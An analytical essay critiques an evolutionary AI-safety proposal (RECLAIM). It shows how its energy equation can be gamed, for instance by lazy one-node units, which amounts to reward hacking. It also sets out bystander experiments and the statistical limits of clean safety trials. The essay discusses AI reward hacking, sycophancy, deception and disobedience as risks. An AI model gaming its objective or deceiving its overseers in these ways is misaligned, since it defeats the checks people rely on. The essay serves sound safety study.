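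In *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, Zare (2026) argues that reward hacking, made-up facts and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) all come from training AI systems to score well on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what developers want. Evolution produced intelligence without a proxy, so Zare proposes growing AI in an artificial ecology called RECLAIM.

### An ecology that feeds on data

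The ecology is a grid populated by small neural networks, or units, which start with 5 to 50 nodes each. Number sequences, text, waveforms and random noise flow across the grid. At each step, a unit predicts the next piece of data to reach it, and its energy E changes according to

E(t+1) = E(t) + αCV − βK − γ

Here V is the volume of data the unit processes, K is the amount of computation it does, and γ is a fixed cost of staying alive. The researcher sets γ and the constants α and β. C is higher for a unit that predicts accurately with few active nodes:

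C = (V_in / V_repr) × e^(−error)

V_in is the number of values in each piece of data, and V_repr is the number of active nodes.

Suppose V_in and V are both 20, α is 0.01, computation uses 0.12 energy and staying alive uses 0.2. A unit with four active nodes and an error of 0.5 has a C of about 3.03. It gains 0.61 energy and ends the step with 0.29 more than it started with. With an error of 2, it would gain only 0.14 and end the step with 0.18 less than it started with.

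A unit dies when its energy runs out. A unit with about twice its starting energy can split, placing a mutated copy of itself in an empty neighbouring cell. During a unit's life, connections that are active while it has an energy surplus get stronger. Units can also feed on the signals that their neighbours emit, and Zare expects this to produce a food chain in which each level handles more abstract patterns than the one below.

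Zare writes that because no person scores the units, there is no reward function to hack and "no human evaluator to deceive". The researcher would instead create conditions in which "harmful behavior is energetically unsustainable". This means giving up direct control, since the researcher chooses the data, the energy requirements and the mutation rates but not what evolves. Zare considers this worthwhile but does not guarantee that the resulting behaviour will be safe. The paper reports no experiment, though Zare is preparing a companion paper with a full protocol.

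### The harm and the biological ingredient

One test is to ask which harm the design reduces, and compared with what. Zare names reward hacking, sycophancy and deception, and compares the ecology with language models trained on human ratings. But a unit that predicts waveforms has no one to flatter, so the comparison would be fair only if both systems did the same job for people. Somebody would then have to select the units or ecologies that did the job well, and might also select units that only appeared to.

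The claim about unsustainable harm has a more basic problem. The energy equation subtracts energy from a unit for computing and for existing, but not for what its output does to anyone, so a harmful signal uses no more energy than a harmless one that takes the same computation. A researcher could add an energy penalty for harm, but would first need a way to measure harm, and that measure would be a proxy, which Zare wants to avoid.

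Zare anticipates the objection that the energy equation is "a fitness function by another name", and replies that it is like gravity, which acts on objects without any purpose, and unlike a teacher, who marks an exam by a human standard. Zare argues that the equation doesn't stand in for another goal, so there is no gap between the two for units to exploit. But Zare wrote the equation in the hope of growing intelligence, and admits that units might survive by memorising easy patterns instead, so there is a gap between what the equation rewards and what its designer wants.

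A test should show which biological feature produces the benefit and whether a matched control would do as well. Zare plans to compare the ecology with conventional evolution, which uses a fitness score, and with a version in which units don't strengthen their connections. Such controls can be informative. For example, wavelets that used no monkey data beat a model of the monkey's visual cortex. An even closer control would leave the ecology unchanged but have a separate program calculate each unit's energy and delete those that reached zero. The same units would survive because the arithmetic would be the same, so calling the equation physics can't make the units any safer.

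### Trying to break it

Another test is whether someone has tried to break this particular design. Zare has started to do so on paper by listing ways units might cheat. A unit could copy its input straight to its output, keep nodes too faintly active to count, memorise short patterns, or shrink to a single node to inflate C. Zare proposes a safeguard against each. For example, staying alive should use enough resources to starve a one-node unit that predicts badly. The need for such a list is hard to reconcile with the claim that there is nothing to hack. Evolution also finds loopholes that designers miss, as it did with the aircraft-landing controllers.

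The safeguard against one-node units appears to fail. Suppose the researchers scale a stream of numbers to have a variance of 1, a common way to normalise data. A unit with one active node that always predicts the average has a mean squared error of 1, so its C is V_in × e⁻¹, or 0.37 × V_in. A unit with three active nodes that predicts perfectly has a C of V_in/3, or 0.33 × V_in. The one-node unit therefore has a higher C despite doing less computing. If the researchers raised the amount a unit needs to stay alive, the three-node unit would die before the one-node unit.

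The flaw is easy to repair. Counting errors five times as much would reduce the lazy unit's C to 0.007 × V_in. Lazy units would also harm only the experiment, but they would effectively be reward hacking.

Outsiders should also attack a running version of the proposed system. They could add units designed to exploit their neighbours. They could also add units that stop learning but keep sending signals, because robots that partly failed in this way did the most damage to swarms.

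### Competence and the example of living things

One test is whether the property survives scaling and training for competence. Zare leaves open whether complex units might develop goals of their own that conflict with staying alive in the ecology. *Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) gives a reason to expect trouble from any capable agent. A robot waiter or nursing-home attendant would need to act without constant guidance, make its own plans and cope with surprises, and those abilities would also let it deceive and disobey.

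Minai concludes that perfect alignment is impossible for an agent with general intelligence, and proposes a more modest standard, bounded alignment, which requires the agent's behaviour to be acceptable almost always to almost everyone it affects. People should expect no more of it than they expect of well-behaved humans and trained animals. This standard is sensible for a single agent, but with many agents it must specify how often "almost always" is. If it means 99.9% of decisions, a million agents that each make one decision a day will behave unacceptably about a thousand times a day.

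Many living things lack the property. All of them have limited energy, and harming others is often a good way to get more, as predators do. Cuckoos trick other birds into raising their chicks, so deception can evolve without a human evaluator. Tierra, which Zare cites as a precedent, evolved parasites. Zare is also counting on food chains and arms races to drive the units towards intelligence. Zare could reply that the units would harm only one another. That may be true while they are confined to a grid, but then the confinement, rather than the energy budget, protects people.

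Minai also looks to biology for safety, but proposes instead to give agents drives and a mental organisation like those of animals, so that people could understand them. These agents would learn values in stages from the start, as children do, whereas developers now train a "wild" model first and civilise it afterwards. Zare, by contrast, expects an alien mind whose concepts need not correspond to human ones. Minai's position paper includes no experiments, and Minai concedes that even deeply learned values may fail under stress, as they do in people.

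### A result that would count as failure

One way to test a proposal is to ask what result its author would accept as failure. Zare predicts that units will specialise in different kinds of data, avoid random noise, form a food chain, evolve differently in separate runs, grow larger networks and use less energy for each improvement in prediction. To Zare's credit, an experiment could prove any of these six predictions wrong. But none of them is about harm, so all six could come true even if many of the units were harmful.

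To test the safety claim, researchers need something that the units can harm. They could add a bystander to the grid, a simple program that does not evolve and stops running if it gets too little data. Units that crowd onto its data stream could make it stop. Before starting, they would define a failure as any run in which the bystander stops within a million steps.

The test would compare three versions with the same units and data. The first would follow Zare's energy equation, the second would select units by an ordinary prediction score, and the third would use that score minus a penalty for taking the bystander's data. The safety claim would fail if Zare's version starved the bystander as often as the second. If Zare's version starved the bystander less often than the second but more often than the third, engineers who wanted to protect the bystander should use the penalty.

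The number of runs needed depends on how often the ordinary version fails. If it starves the bystander in 40% of runs, about 62 runs of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 20%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. If it fails in only 1% of runs, detecting a fall to 0.5% would take about 3,679 runs of each. Kaur (2026) calculates the latter figure for safety tests of AI models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The researchers should therefore first make data scarce enough for the ordinary version to fail often.

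They also have to count runs rather than units. Ten thousand units that share ancestors and a grid count as one trial of what evolution will produce. When trials are only somewhat alike, Kaur divides their number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group of similar trials and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 300 trials count as about 158 independent trials.

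Finally, the researchers need to know whether their test can detect a harmful ecology. Kaur recommends a positive control, which here would be an ecology seeded with units built to drain the bystander's stream. Suppose the test flags 90% of harmful ecologies and 10% of safe ones. A clean result is then nine times as likely from a safe ecology as from a harmful one. If the test instead flags 85% of safe ecologies, a clean result is only 1.5 times as likely from a safe one, so it is weak evidence of safety.

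### What 300 clean trials support

Suppose the researchers ran Zare's ecology 300 times and the bystander always survived. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

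An ecology that failed 1% of the time would still pass all 300 runs about one time in twenty, so 300 clean runs support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1%. To support a claim that the rate is below one in 100,000, the researchers would need about 300,000 clean runs.

Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a drug trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to also ask how thoroughly the trial's investigators looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Length matters for an ecology too, since a run of a million steps can't reveal a harmful strategy that takes ten million steps to evolve.

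The 3/n limit applies only when conditions arise in the same way as they did in the test, but an attacker chooses the conditions. A system that fails on one input in 10,000 has a 97% chance of passing 300 random trials, yet it will fail every time an attacker uses that input. Only a search for the worst input, such as an adaptive test, provides evidence about how the system will perform against attackers.

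The limit also doesn't cover conditions that the trials left out. If all 300 runs used number sequences and text, the ecology could still starve the bystander every time it received video. Kaur compared two popular collections of harmful requests with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users and found signs of this gap. Prompts within the collections were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The collections may still resemble real attackers' requests, but nobody has published enough of those to check.

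A record of failed single attempts can also be misleading about repeated attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps, where an AI agent has failed ten separate tests of each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these results support a limit of 1% on the risk that it completes the task within 169 attempts at single steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they support that limit for only 10 attempts.

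Evolution often preserves progress, because a lineage that finds the first step of a harmful strategy can pass it on to its descendants. The calculation also assumes that the agent is never more likely to succeed in use than it was in the test, and an evolving population could easily break that assumption.

### Whether such ideas deserve a test

Zare's safety claim was never tested by the standard applied to earlier proposals, but it may still be true. Zare acknowledges several of the paper's weaknesses, and it would be unreasonable to expect a lone author to run thousands of ecologies before publishing an idea.

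The amount of evidence needed should depend on what could go wrong. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe system a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who starts with even odds that the system is safe. If an unsafe system does harm in 1% of trials and an acceptable one in 0.5%, the regulator needs 915 trials without harm before approving release. If those rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the number rises to 9,204. No one is about to deploy networks of 50 nodes, so a few dozen runs with a bystander would be a proportionate start for RECLAIM.

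Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the best argument for funding such tests. They recommend several layers of protection, as in a nuclear power station. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, independently, all ten will fail together once in ten billion times. If they all fail in the same circumstances, the combined risk is still 10%. A mediocre technique that fails in different circumstances from the others can therefore reduce the risk more than a good one that shares their weaknesses.

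Dung and Mai checked seven techniques against seven general types of failure, such as deception by the AI early in training or a sudden jump in its abilities. Training on human ratings was vulnerable to five of the seven. Training on ratings by another AI and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one were each vulnerable to six. Many of these weaknesses come from the standard way of training language models, which all three techniques rely on.

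Dung and Mai's one example of safety by design, which means building a system so that its structure makes it safe, is Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI. It would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. They found it clearly vulnerable only to what they call the safety tax, the performance that developers give up for safety. For the foreseeable future, such a system would probably be much less capable than ordinary ones, so companies would have a strong incentive not to use it. These ratings are their judgments, not experimental results.

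Minai's argument suggests that a system without goals of its own could not do the work people want from general AI. This is plausible for a robot waiter but less plausible for a system that only answers scientists' questions, so the value of safety by design depends partly on the job the system does.

RECLAIM uses neither human ratings nor the usual training method, so it may well fail in different circumstances from current systems. However, it would have to replace a language model rather than protect one, and networks that predict waveforms are far from able to do that. Switching to it would mean giving up nearly all of the system's value. A biological feature that engineers can add to an existing model, such as retinal sampling in front of a vision network, is much easier to try and can work alongside other protections.
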